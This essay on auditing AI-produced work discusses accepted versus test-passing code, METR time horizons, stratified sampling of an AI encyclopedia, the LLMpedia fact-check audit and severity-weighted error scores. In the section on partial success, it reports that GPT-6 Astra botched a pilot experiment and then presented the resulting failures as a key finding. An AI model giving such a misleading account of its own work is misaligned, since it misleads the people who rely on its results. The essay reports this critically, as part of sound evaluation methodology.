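A program can find two entries with the same text, but adaptations are harder to detect. Law scored how close pairs of articles were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Across 10,000 pairs in which Grokipedia and Wikipedia covered the same subject, the average score was 0.79, compared with 0.62 when he paired articles at random. Other web pages that ranked for the same search terms scored about 0.61, so a shared subject probably doesn't explain all of the resemblance. Still, two encyclopedia articles about a river will resemble each other more than either resembles a hotel's page about it, even if they were written independently. The scores can help an auditor choose which pairs to read side by side, but they don't show how many entries are adaptations.

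Imported and repeated work can inflate code counts as well. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to which developers had added 7,524 pull requests between April 2025 and June 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that becomes part of the main code when someone with authority merges it. Before estimating how much work the changes contained, Epoch AI removed code that developers had written elsewhere and imported whole, and code that they had taken out and later restored. Only six pull requests were of either kind, and the trend was the same without them. Removing such code may change a total very little, but an auditor can't know that without doing it.

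Epoch AI then had three language models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with changes estimated at 24 hours or more of work rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later. This method is more careful than Klarna's conversion of chats into full-time agents, because it counts only merged changes and is published. But the estimates are rough. For the median change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

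### Accepted work

*Accepted work* is output that a competent recipient would use as delivered. Companies often report something easier to measure, such as whether a program passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much the two can differ.

The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An automated grader marks a solution as correct if it passes the tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what to merge, from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them.

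METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68 percent baseline, so if the maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the automated grader's scores averaged about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted scores.

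Without the baseline, an auditor would be comparing the AI with a standard that the projects' own developers meet only about two-thirds of the time. But the baseline comes from just 47 solutions, so by a standard calculation the true figure could be from about 55 to 81 percent. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error margins. If the true figure were about 55 percent, the models' adjusted scores would be almost a quarter higher.

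The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the original problem. A competent programmer could probably tidy the code quickly, but a change that doesn't fix the problem may be worthless.

The agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code. The maintainers ignored missing tests that they would normally have asked for, which favoured the AI, but they might also have recognised solutions that their projects had already merged, which would have favoured the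 humans.

Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests rejected working solutions because they lacked details that were never in the instructions. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. A pass rate from such tests can be too high or too low, and the only way to tell which is to examine the tasks.

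For other kinds of work, the best evidence on acceptance is probably *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, across 23 fields. People then judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on six projects, or 2.5 percent. Nearly half of the failures fell below a professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed.

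Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the same index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so an audit that relied on the 2025 result would badly underrate current systems. But a client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would still get worse work on most of them than a freelancer would produce.

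Fable 5.2 did less well against an institution's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Both the tasks and the comparator differ from those in the freelance projects, so the contrast doesn't show how much each contributed to the weaker result. Even so, it could be truthfully said both that Fable 5.2 equals human professionals on two-fifths of projects and that it can't yet do a research institute's work.

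### What "completed" means when success is partial

Some tests give credit for part of a job. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's earlier test on Epoch's tasks, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. Yet Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

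The missing 35 percent can include the part that matters most. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader could award points for the experiment's design, code and presentation, but the finding would mislead anyone who relied on it.

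Other figures concern whole tasks that a system finishes only some of the time. The best known is METR's *time horizon*. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. This length measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent takes, and agents usually work several times faster than people.

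In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Half of the attempts at that length fail, so "AI completes 27-hour tasks" would overstate the result. A user who needs dependable results should ask for the horizon at a higher success rate.

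The curve has a simple form. If *H* is the 50 percent horizon, *t* is the length of a task and *p* is the chance of success, then

p ÷ (1 − p) = (H ÷ t)^β

where β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is 1 and *p* is one half. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so these two figures give a β of about 0.81. The other figures below follow from the formula. The right-hand column assumes, for illustration, that a model with a 27-hour horizon has the same β.

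| Required success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80 percent | 25 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 95 percent | 4 minutes | 44 minutes |

On these assumptions, a user who can tolerate one failure in twenty can rely on the newer model for tasks of about 45 minutes, which is still a large advance on GPT-5. The 95 percent row is the least certain, because METR doesn't publish horizons at very high reliability, which would take many more tasks to measure. Even the 80 percent horizon depends partly on the fitted curve. METR (2026) cautions that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon.

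A model with a 50 percent success rate can still be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart beforehand would get much more out of the model than you would expect from the average. Without that knowledge, the user has to check every result.

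The horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks at the time. METR has since added longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single value.

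A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Work inside companies seems to be harder for AI than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how agents performed in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed without help 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models. Someone who heard only the 46 percent figure might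 overestimate the agents on those coding tasks and underestimate them on training-run checks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons at 80 percent success on the companies' internal work. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, against a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. The real gap is probably smaller, because he derived the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability, and METR later reported a horizon about that long at only 50 percent success. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. A large gap is still plausible, since METR describes its own tasks as cleaner than most paid work and expects horizons to vary enormously between fields.

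Work that requires judgement can be harder still. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A count of the evaluations produced would have included none that METR would have used.

### Released and used

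An accepted item may still never reach anyone. The clearest evidence comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the first lines of code to the finished release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

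The tools came in three generations: programs that complete lines as the developer types, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. With all three, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. Commits rose by 180 percent, pull requests by about 150 percent, and the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Executives often quote the share of their company's code that AI writes, which measures the first of these stages, writing lines of code.

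Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, because people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. The elasticity describes how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, code *C* and human effort *E* combine as

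Output = (½·C⁻³ + ½·E⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1, and doubling the code raises it by 21 percent. As the amount of code grows without limit, its term in the formula shrinks to zero, and output approaches a ceiling 26 percent above its starting level. Only more human effort, or AI that takes over some of that effort, can raise the ceiling.

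Releases still measure what developers produce, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, although the increase was mild on Google Play and the number hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, as measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest number of users.

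The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where one program with a few dozen users can be valuable. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, through downloads and ratings. Still, the results are evidence against treating a rise in code as an equal rise in what users get. The paper also cites research by Reimers and Waldfogel on Amazon, where language models tripled the number of new books between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

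For Grokipedia the gap between output and use is much wider. Law estimated that search engines sent it about 1.3 million page views a month in early 2026, compared with 2.1 billion for Wikipedia, or 1,615 times as many. Wikipedia's larger number of pages explains little of the difference. Grokipedia received about 1.8 of these views for each page the crawler had found, and Wikipedia received 564, still a ratio of more than 300. These are a marketing company's estimates and leave out people who go to either site directly, but they are consistent with DiResta and Robertson's finding that millions of Grokipedia's minor pages had no recorded visits.

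Low readership doesn't prove that the articles are bad. When Law made the comparison, the crawler had first found Grokipedia's pages an average of 67 days earlier and Wikipedia's more than nine years earlier, and search engines tend to rank established sites with many incoming links higher. AI systems such as ChatGPT also use both sites, and they cited Wikipedia 70 times as often as Grokipedia, a far smaller gap than the one in search traffic. An auditor who counted only human visits would miss people who read Grokipedia's content in a chatbot's answer.

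Counting an entry as "used" after a single visit also sets a low standard, since the visitor may have left at once or believed something false. An entry without readers can still have value. In the invented case, one of the 400,000 distinct entries that have never had a reader might describe a rare poison. The first person to need that entry would be relying on text that no earlier reader had the chance to correct.

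## Sampling popular and obscure items

Nobody can check all 900,000 distinct entries in the invented AI reference work, so an auditor has to check a sample, and the result depends heavily on how the auditor chooses it. People who try out an AI encyclopedia usually look up subjects they already know, as Adair and Sanger did with the articles about themselves. These readers notice errors that others would miss, but they rarely think to look up a minor stream or a forgotten chemist.

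Choosing entries at random avoids that bias but picks few of the most-read entries. In the invented case, the 50,000 most-read entries draw 90 percent of all reads, another 450,000 draw the other 10 percent, and 400,000 draw none. If the auditor picks 900 entries at random, only about 50 will be from the most-read group, which is too few to judge the pages people mostly use well. If the auditor instead picks 900 page views at random from the server logs, about 810 will be of the most-read entries and none will be of the unread ones.

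### Drawing a stratified sample

*Stratified sampling* means dividing the items into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The auditor starts with a complete list of entries, preferably from the publisher's database, since a search page may leave out obscure ones. The auditor then sorts the list by number of reads, divides it into strata and uses a random number generator to choose entries from each. The publisher shouldn't know the choices in advance, because it could correct those entries first.

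The checkers should not know whether a person or an AI wrote an entry, or which stratum it belongs to. The auditor therefore mixes in entries from the human work and gives all the entries the same layout, though some checkers will still recognise an AI's style. Checkers should spend as much effort on obscure entries as on famous ones, because errors about famous subjects are easier to find.

The auditor then combines the results:

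Overall error rate = W₁·p₁ + W₂·p₂ + W₃·p₃

Here *p* is the share of a stratum's checked entries that have an error, and *W* is the stratum's weight. The weights add up to 1. Weighting each stratum by its share of all entries gives an *item-weighted rate*, in which every entry counts equally. Weighting by share of all reads gives a *use-weighted rate*.

Suppose the checkers look for critical errors, meaning those that could cause serious harm or make the whole entry unfit for use, and find the following.

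| Stratum | Entries | Share of entries | Share of reads | Critical error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most read | 50,000 | 5.6% | 90% | 2% |
| Less read | 450,000 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Never read | 400,000 | 44.4% | 0% | 30% |

Use-weighted rate = 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 10% + 0 × 30% = 2.8%

Item-weighted rate = 0.056 × 2% + 0.50 × 10% + 0.444 × 30% = 18.4%

Both figures are accurate, so the publisher could advertise the lower one while a critic quotes the higher one. About 166,000 entries have a critical error, and no one has ever read 120,000 of those.

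The best way to divide the checks among strata also depends on which rate the auditor wants. The estimate is most precise when the number of checks in each stratum is proportional to *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). With 900 checks, the best split for the use-weighted rate is about 727 in the most-read stratum, 173 in the less-read one and none in the unread one. For the item-weighted rate, it is about 19, 374 and 507, in the same order. The auditor doesn't know *p* beforehand and has to guess it or run a small pilot. A simple compromise is 300 checks in each stratum, which gives margins of error of about 1.5 percentage points for the use-weighted rate and 3 points for the item-weighted one.

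Reads also vary within a stratum. A few hundred entries may draw most of the traffic in the top group, and if they are unusually accurate, the 2.8 percent figure is too high. Using more strata reduces this problem.

### Weighting by item or by use

Weighting items by use is right when the question is how often people run into errors. In the invented case, a page that someone opens has a 2.8 percent chance of containing a critical error. Weighting by use also suits a customer service assistant, because a wrong answer to a common question affects more people than a wrong answer to a rare one.

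Item weights are appropriate when each item matters regardless of who reads it. For example, if a woman's biography wrongly says that she has a criminal conviction, she could lose a job because one employer read it, and an accurate entry about a film star, read by millions, would not reduce that harm.

Use weights also assume that people will keep reading the same things. An entry with no reads gets a weight of zero, although somebody may open it tomorrow. The auditor can test how much this matters by assuming that, say, 1 percent of future reads will go to entries that nobody has opened yet. The use-weighted rate then rises from 2.8 to about 3.1 percent. This is a small change for readers as a group, but anyone who opens such an entry still faces a 30 percent chance of a critical error.

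Item weights can be unfair to an AI work that covers more subjects than the human one. Editors who leave out obscure subjects make no errors about them, so the human work may have a lower overall error rate without being more accurate on any subject. The auditor should compare the two works on the subjects both cover, and report the error rate of the AI's extra entries separately. A reader can then decide whether an entry with, say, a 30 percent chance of a critical error is better than no entry.

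### When the sample contains no errors

A publisher might report that experts checked 300 random entries and found no critical errors. That is good evidence, but it doesn't show that there are none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* entries without hitting one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5 percent:

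(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean entries, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 9,000 critical errors in a work of 900,000 entries. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 clean entries.

The rule assumes that the checkers recognise every critical error. If they catch only 80 percent, the limit for 300 entries rises to 1.25 percent. The limit also applies only to the group the entries came from. If all 300 were from the most-read stratum, they give no limit for the other 850,000. If the auditor had drawn 100 from each stratum, the limit for each would be 3 percent.

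### LLMpedia

LLMpedia is an AI-written encyclopedia about the same size as the invented one, and its makers have published a sample-based audit of it. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini write 1,008,947 articles from memory. The model started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who led scientific research during the Second World War. Each link in that article was a candidate for another article, whose links led to more. The system merged duplicates and dropped subjects that were too general, such as "engineer". The project also produced smaller encyclopedias with two other models, and its total bill for commercial AI services was about $3,500.

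To check an article, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten single-fact claims from it. The system searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article could not influence the results. GPT-4.1 nano then judged whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide. Saeed and Razniewski also call claims with insufficient evidence unverifiable.

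Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 of 1,000 randomly drawn articles. In those 567 articles, the judge marked 68.4 percent of claims as supported, 1.2 percent as refuted and 30.5 percent as unverifiable. For the other 433 subjects, the system searched a vetted list of other sites, including encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. It found usable evidence on 311 subjects, and the judge marked 57.6 percent of the claims in those articles as supported. Neither figure includes the remaining 122 subjects. If all claims in their articles are treated as unsupported, support across all 1,000 articles is about 57 percent.

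Saeed and Razniewski also took a stratified sample, grouping articles by how many links separated them from the first article. The last three columns cover only subjects that have Wikipedia articles.

| Links from the first article | Articles sampled | On Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
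| 3 | 200 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 200 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 200 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94 percent figure comes from only ten articles, but the decline from 84.6 to 56 percent rests on much larger samples. Wikipedia's coverage falls with distance from Vannevar Bush, which suggests that more distant subjects tend to be more obscure, though distance and obscurity aren't the same. The strata also need weights, because about 96 percent of the subjects the system accepted were at least four links from Bush. Without weights, the six support rates average 76 percent, well above the 68.4 percent in the random sample.

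GPT-5-mini did much better on popular subjects. When it wrote about 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on the English Wikipedia, the judge found support for 86 percent of its claims, compared with 79.1 percent for Grokipedia's articles on the same subjects. The judge refuted 0.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims and 1.8 percent of Grokipedia's. This comparison of the two systems is useful, but it can't give an error rate for Grokipedia's millions of minor pages.

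#### Why "unverifiable" does not mean "false"

The instructions to the judge use a school as an example. If an article gives the school's founding year as 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence covers only the school's location in Paris and its art programmes, the claim is unverifiable, and 1920 may well be right. Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), includes a real example, an article on the annual meeting of a society for computational linguistics. Wikipedia's text supported four of the article's ten claims and left six undecided, five of which were supported by the other vetted sites.

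Assuming that unverifiable claims are true would be just as wrong. *LLMpedia* attributes the decline in support to evidence that doesn't cover what the model knows, noting that the refuted share stayed at 2 percent or less at every distance. But a model that made up plausible details about minor subjects would produce the same pattern, since no source would contradict those details. The companion paper is more careful and says that the evidence can't distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention. It also warns that some of the subjects may not exist. An invented subject would probably have no usable evidence, so the audit would leave it out of the rates.

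If the judge's other verdicts are correct, the share of false claims in the random sample's Wikipedia-covered articles could be from 1.2 percent to almost 32 percent. At six links out, the range is 1 to 44 percent. An auditor could narrow these ranges by giving some of the unverifiable claims to specialists with access to archives and printed books.

#### The limits of the judge and the model

GPT-4.1 nano makes mistakes too. A human expert reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "insufficient" ones. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out. That doesn't hold for the full audit, because the expert reviewed equal numbers of each verdict, while "supported" was 57 times as common as "refuted" in the random sample. If 4 in 33 "supported" verdicts were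 wrong throughout, true support would be about 60 to 62 percent instead of 68.4. Some of the claims wrongly marked "supported" could be false, and even a few of those would multiply the refuted rate, which is only 1.2 percent. This correction is rough because it relies on only 33 verdicts of each kind, but it shows that an auditor should check the most common verdict most heavily.

GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and it ran on its lowest reasoning setting without a search tool. Today's leading models store more facts, and a company building a commercial encyclopedia would give its model a way to look things up. So 68.4 percent is a poor estimate of what the best systems can do now. The gap between popular and obscure subjects is more likely to persist in those systems, although it may be smaller.

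### Why fixed question sets miss the long tail

Developers usually measure a model's knowledge with a fixed set of questions. Whoever writes a question has to think of the subject and know the answer, so the questions tend to be about things that are well documented. Saeed and Razniewski contrast LLMpedia's 68.4 percent with leading models' scores of above 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The two figures aren't really comparable, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question by elimination and some of LLMpedia's unverifiable claims are surely right. The difference between 86 percent on heavily edited subjects and 68.4 percent on random ones is better evidence, because the model and the method were the same.

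Question sets also go out of date as models improve. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. It deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. When it launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12 percent wrong and declines or only partly answers the rest. Before releasing this version in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had to replace questions that had become too easy. The test doesn't grade its questions by obscurity, so the 79 percent doesn't measure accuracy on obscure items.

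Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tried to test models' knowledge of rare facts directly. They started with web pages that a quality filter had rejected, because such pages contain facts that models seldom see in training. They then looked for facts on which sources disagree. For instance, some pages say that Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. The models have to answer the resulting 1,094 questions without looking anything up, and a complete answer gives every documented version of the fact.

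Of 32 models, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did best. It answered 52.4 percent of the questions completely and 45.3 percent partially, and failed on 2.4 percent. Size made a large difference. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model failed on 81 percent of the questions and the largest on 8.5 percent.

These results suggest that the best models have stored at least one version of nearly all these facts. But many of the facts are less rare than their origin implies. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers, which removed facts that hardly anyone had recorded, and at least one subject, Mother Teresa, is famous. A partial answer can also be adequate, since a reference work that gives the right birthday may not need to mention the wrong one.

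Other studies compare popular and rare subjects within the same test, though on older models. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had models write longer texts and scored their factual accuracy from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular subjects, depending on the type and region, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a different pattern in the later GPT-5.4. The share of the model's statements that were correct rose only slightly, from 76 percent for the least popular third of subjects to 79 percent for the most popular third, while the share of known facts it produced rose from 24 to 39 percent. On obscure subjects, GPT-5.4 mostly left facts out instead of getting them wrong. An auditor who counts only errors would miss these omissions, so the checkers should also note important facts that an entry lacks.

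*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers an explanation for such omissions. It compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of Wikipedia's pages. Leading models had stored the rare facts almost as often as the common ones, with a gap of about five percentage points, but had much more trouble recalling them. If poor recall causes the omissions, better prompting or training could improve a model's entries on obscure subjects without making the model larger.

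### Machine translation in small languages

An AI encyclopedia can offer every article in dozens of languages, but in some of them even popular subjects have few readers who could catch a mistake. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. Its Wikipedia drew only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades, according to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the Wikimedia language committee's decision to close it. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article, describes how Kenneth Wehr, a German who had taken over running the edition, began by deleting almost everything because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise.

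Greenlandic is an extreme case, but translated and automated articles are common in other small editions. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) examined articles on a set of shared subjects and flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles as the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 7 percent or less in most European languages. A flag isn't evidence of an error, since a person may have corrected the translation. But *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites earlier research that found some small editions contained machine-translated text that native speakers couldn't understand.

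Fluent translations can be harder to check than nonsense. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, March 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors had restricted several paid contributors because their AI translations added errors. Larger communities have this problem too. On the Korean Wikipedia, which has many more editors than the Greenlandic one, a translation tool called WikiVault produced articles faster than people reviewed them. One editor interviewed for *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) counted 3,366 translated articles still waiting for review. Another saw little need for extensive review, because the tool's translations were hard to tell from the editor's own.

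The harm can spread beyond the few people who open these pages because developers train language models on Wikipedia, which may be one of the largest collections of text available in a small language. The training data includes pages that nobody visits along with the popular ones, so item weights are the right choice here, even for an edition with almost no readers.

An auditor of a multilingual work should treat each language as a separate stratum and have native speakers check it. Reader reports are a poor substitute because an edition with hardly any fluent readers will receive few complaints, however bad its articles are.

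## Grading errors by severity

In the invented case, the checkers looked for critical errors, but they will also have found many smaller faults, such as dates off by a year and clumsy sentences. Counting every error equally would give a wrong drug dose the same weight as a misplaced comma. The auditor should instead group errors by the harm they can do and assign each group a weight.

### Writing the classes before grading

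The auditor should write down the severity classes, with examples, before anyone grades an entry. Checkers who decide what counts as serious while they read will probably be harsher on whichever work they already distrust. A scheme for a reference work might look like this.

| Class | Test | False statement | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Would not mislead a reader about anything important | Dates a poet's lesser prize a year late | Leaves out where the poet went to school |
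| Major | Would mislead a reader about something people look the subject up for | Names the wrong inventor | Presents a theory without mentioning that later experiments refuted it |
| Critical | Could cause serious harm or makes the whole entry unfit for use | Gives ten times the safe dose of a drug | Describes a mushroom without mentioning that it is deadly |

An error's severity class depends on its consequences, not its size. A date that is off by a year is minor in a poet's biography but could be major in an entry on when a tax law takes effect.

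Omissions have their own column because readers looking for false statements tend not to notice what an entry leaves out. Before opening either work, an expert can list the facts that any adequate entry on the subject should contain, and then check both entries against the list.

Two experts should grade each entry separately, without knowing who wrote it or what the other expert decided. The auditor should publish how often they agreed, but the raw percentage can be flattering. Suppose each expert calls 90 percent of errors minor and 10 percent serious. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

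κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two experts agree on 90 percent of errors, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a kappa that low, the auditor should probably rewrite the classes and grade again.

The experts must also grade the human work by the same scheme. A list of an AI system's errors often shocks people because they have never seen a similar list for the encyclopedia they already use.

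### Weights and scores in translation

Translation companies and their clients have long needed to score work in which some errors matter far more than others. Many use Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, which applies to both human and machine translation. A reviewer marks each error in a sample of the text and gives it a type, such as grammar or terminology, and a severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the scheme, gives the default multipliers as 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for the most severe level, which other MQM documents call critical. Each type of error can also have its own weight, which is 1 unless the client changes it. The penalty for one type is then

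Penalty = type weight × (1 × minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors)

The reviewer adds up the penalties for all types and adjusts the total for the length of the text. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines the quality score as

Quality score = 100 × (1 − adjusted penalty total)

In the simplest version, the adjusted total is penalty points per word. A 1,000-word translation with ten minor errors, one major and one critical has 10 + 5 + 25 = 40 points and scores 96. A translation of the same length with 40 minor errors also scores 96. If the client accepts anything above 95, both pass, even if the critical error is a dose ten times too high. A sensible auditor therefore fails any item with a critical error, whatever its score.

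The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) uses different weights. It multiplies minor errors by 50, major ones by 150 and critical ones by 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30, and defines a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use or reuse. Neither set of weights measures harm, so an auditor who borrows one still has to explain why it suits the work being judged.

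### How the weights decide the invented case

Suppose the experts find the following errors in the invented case. The figures are per 100 times an entry is read, so popular entries count for more, as in the use-weighted rate. The 2.8 critical errors match that rate if each affected entry has only one critical error.

| | AI work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 40 | 60 |
| Major errors | 6 | 8 |
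| Critical errors | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| All errors | 48.8 | 68.5 |

The AI work has 29 percent fewer errors, and its publisher could truthfully advertise that. With MQM's default weights, however, it does worse:

AI work: 40 × 1 + 6 × 5 + 2.8 × 25 = 140

Human work: 60 × 1 + 8 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 112.5

Half of the AI work's penalty comes from its critical errors, which are only about 6 percent of the total. To find the critical weight *w* at which the two works tie, set their scores equal:

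70 + 2.8w = 100 + 0.5w, which gives w ≈ 13

The AI work wins with any lower weight and loses with any higher one.

| Weights (minor, major, critical) | AI work | Human work | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 48.8 | 68.5 | AI |
| 1, 5, 10 | 98 | 105 | AI |
| 1, 5, 25 | 140 | 112.5 | Human |
| 1, 3, 30 | 142 | 99 | Human |

The choice of weights can therefore decide the winner, so the auditor should fix and justify them before seeing any results. One way to justify them is by cost. If a minor error costs a reader or editor about $5 in wasted time and a critical error does $500 of damage on average, the critical weight should be 100. Those figures are guesses, but a guess about costs is easier to dispute than a weight of 25 given without a reason. The table of classes defines a critical error as one that can cause serious harm, and it's hard to see why 13 clumsy sentences would be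 as bad. I therefore expect most reasonable weights for a general reference work to favour the human one.

The result is still uncertain because the rarest errors carry the most weight. With 300 checks in each stratum, the margin of error on the AI work's critical error rate was about 1.5 percentage points. The true rate could be from 1.3 to 4.3 critical errors per 100 entries, which would put the AI work's score between about 103 and 178. That range includes the human work's score of 112.5. The auditor would need more checks, mostly of popular entries, before concluding that either work was better.

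### Errors in human reference works

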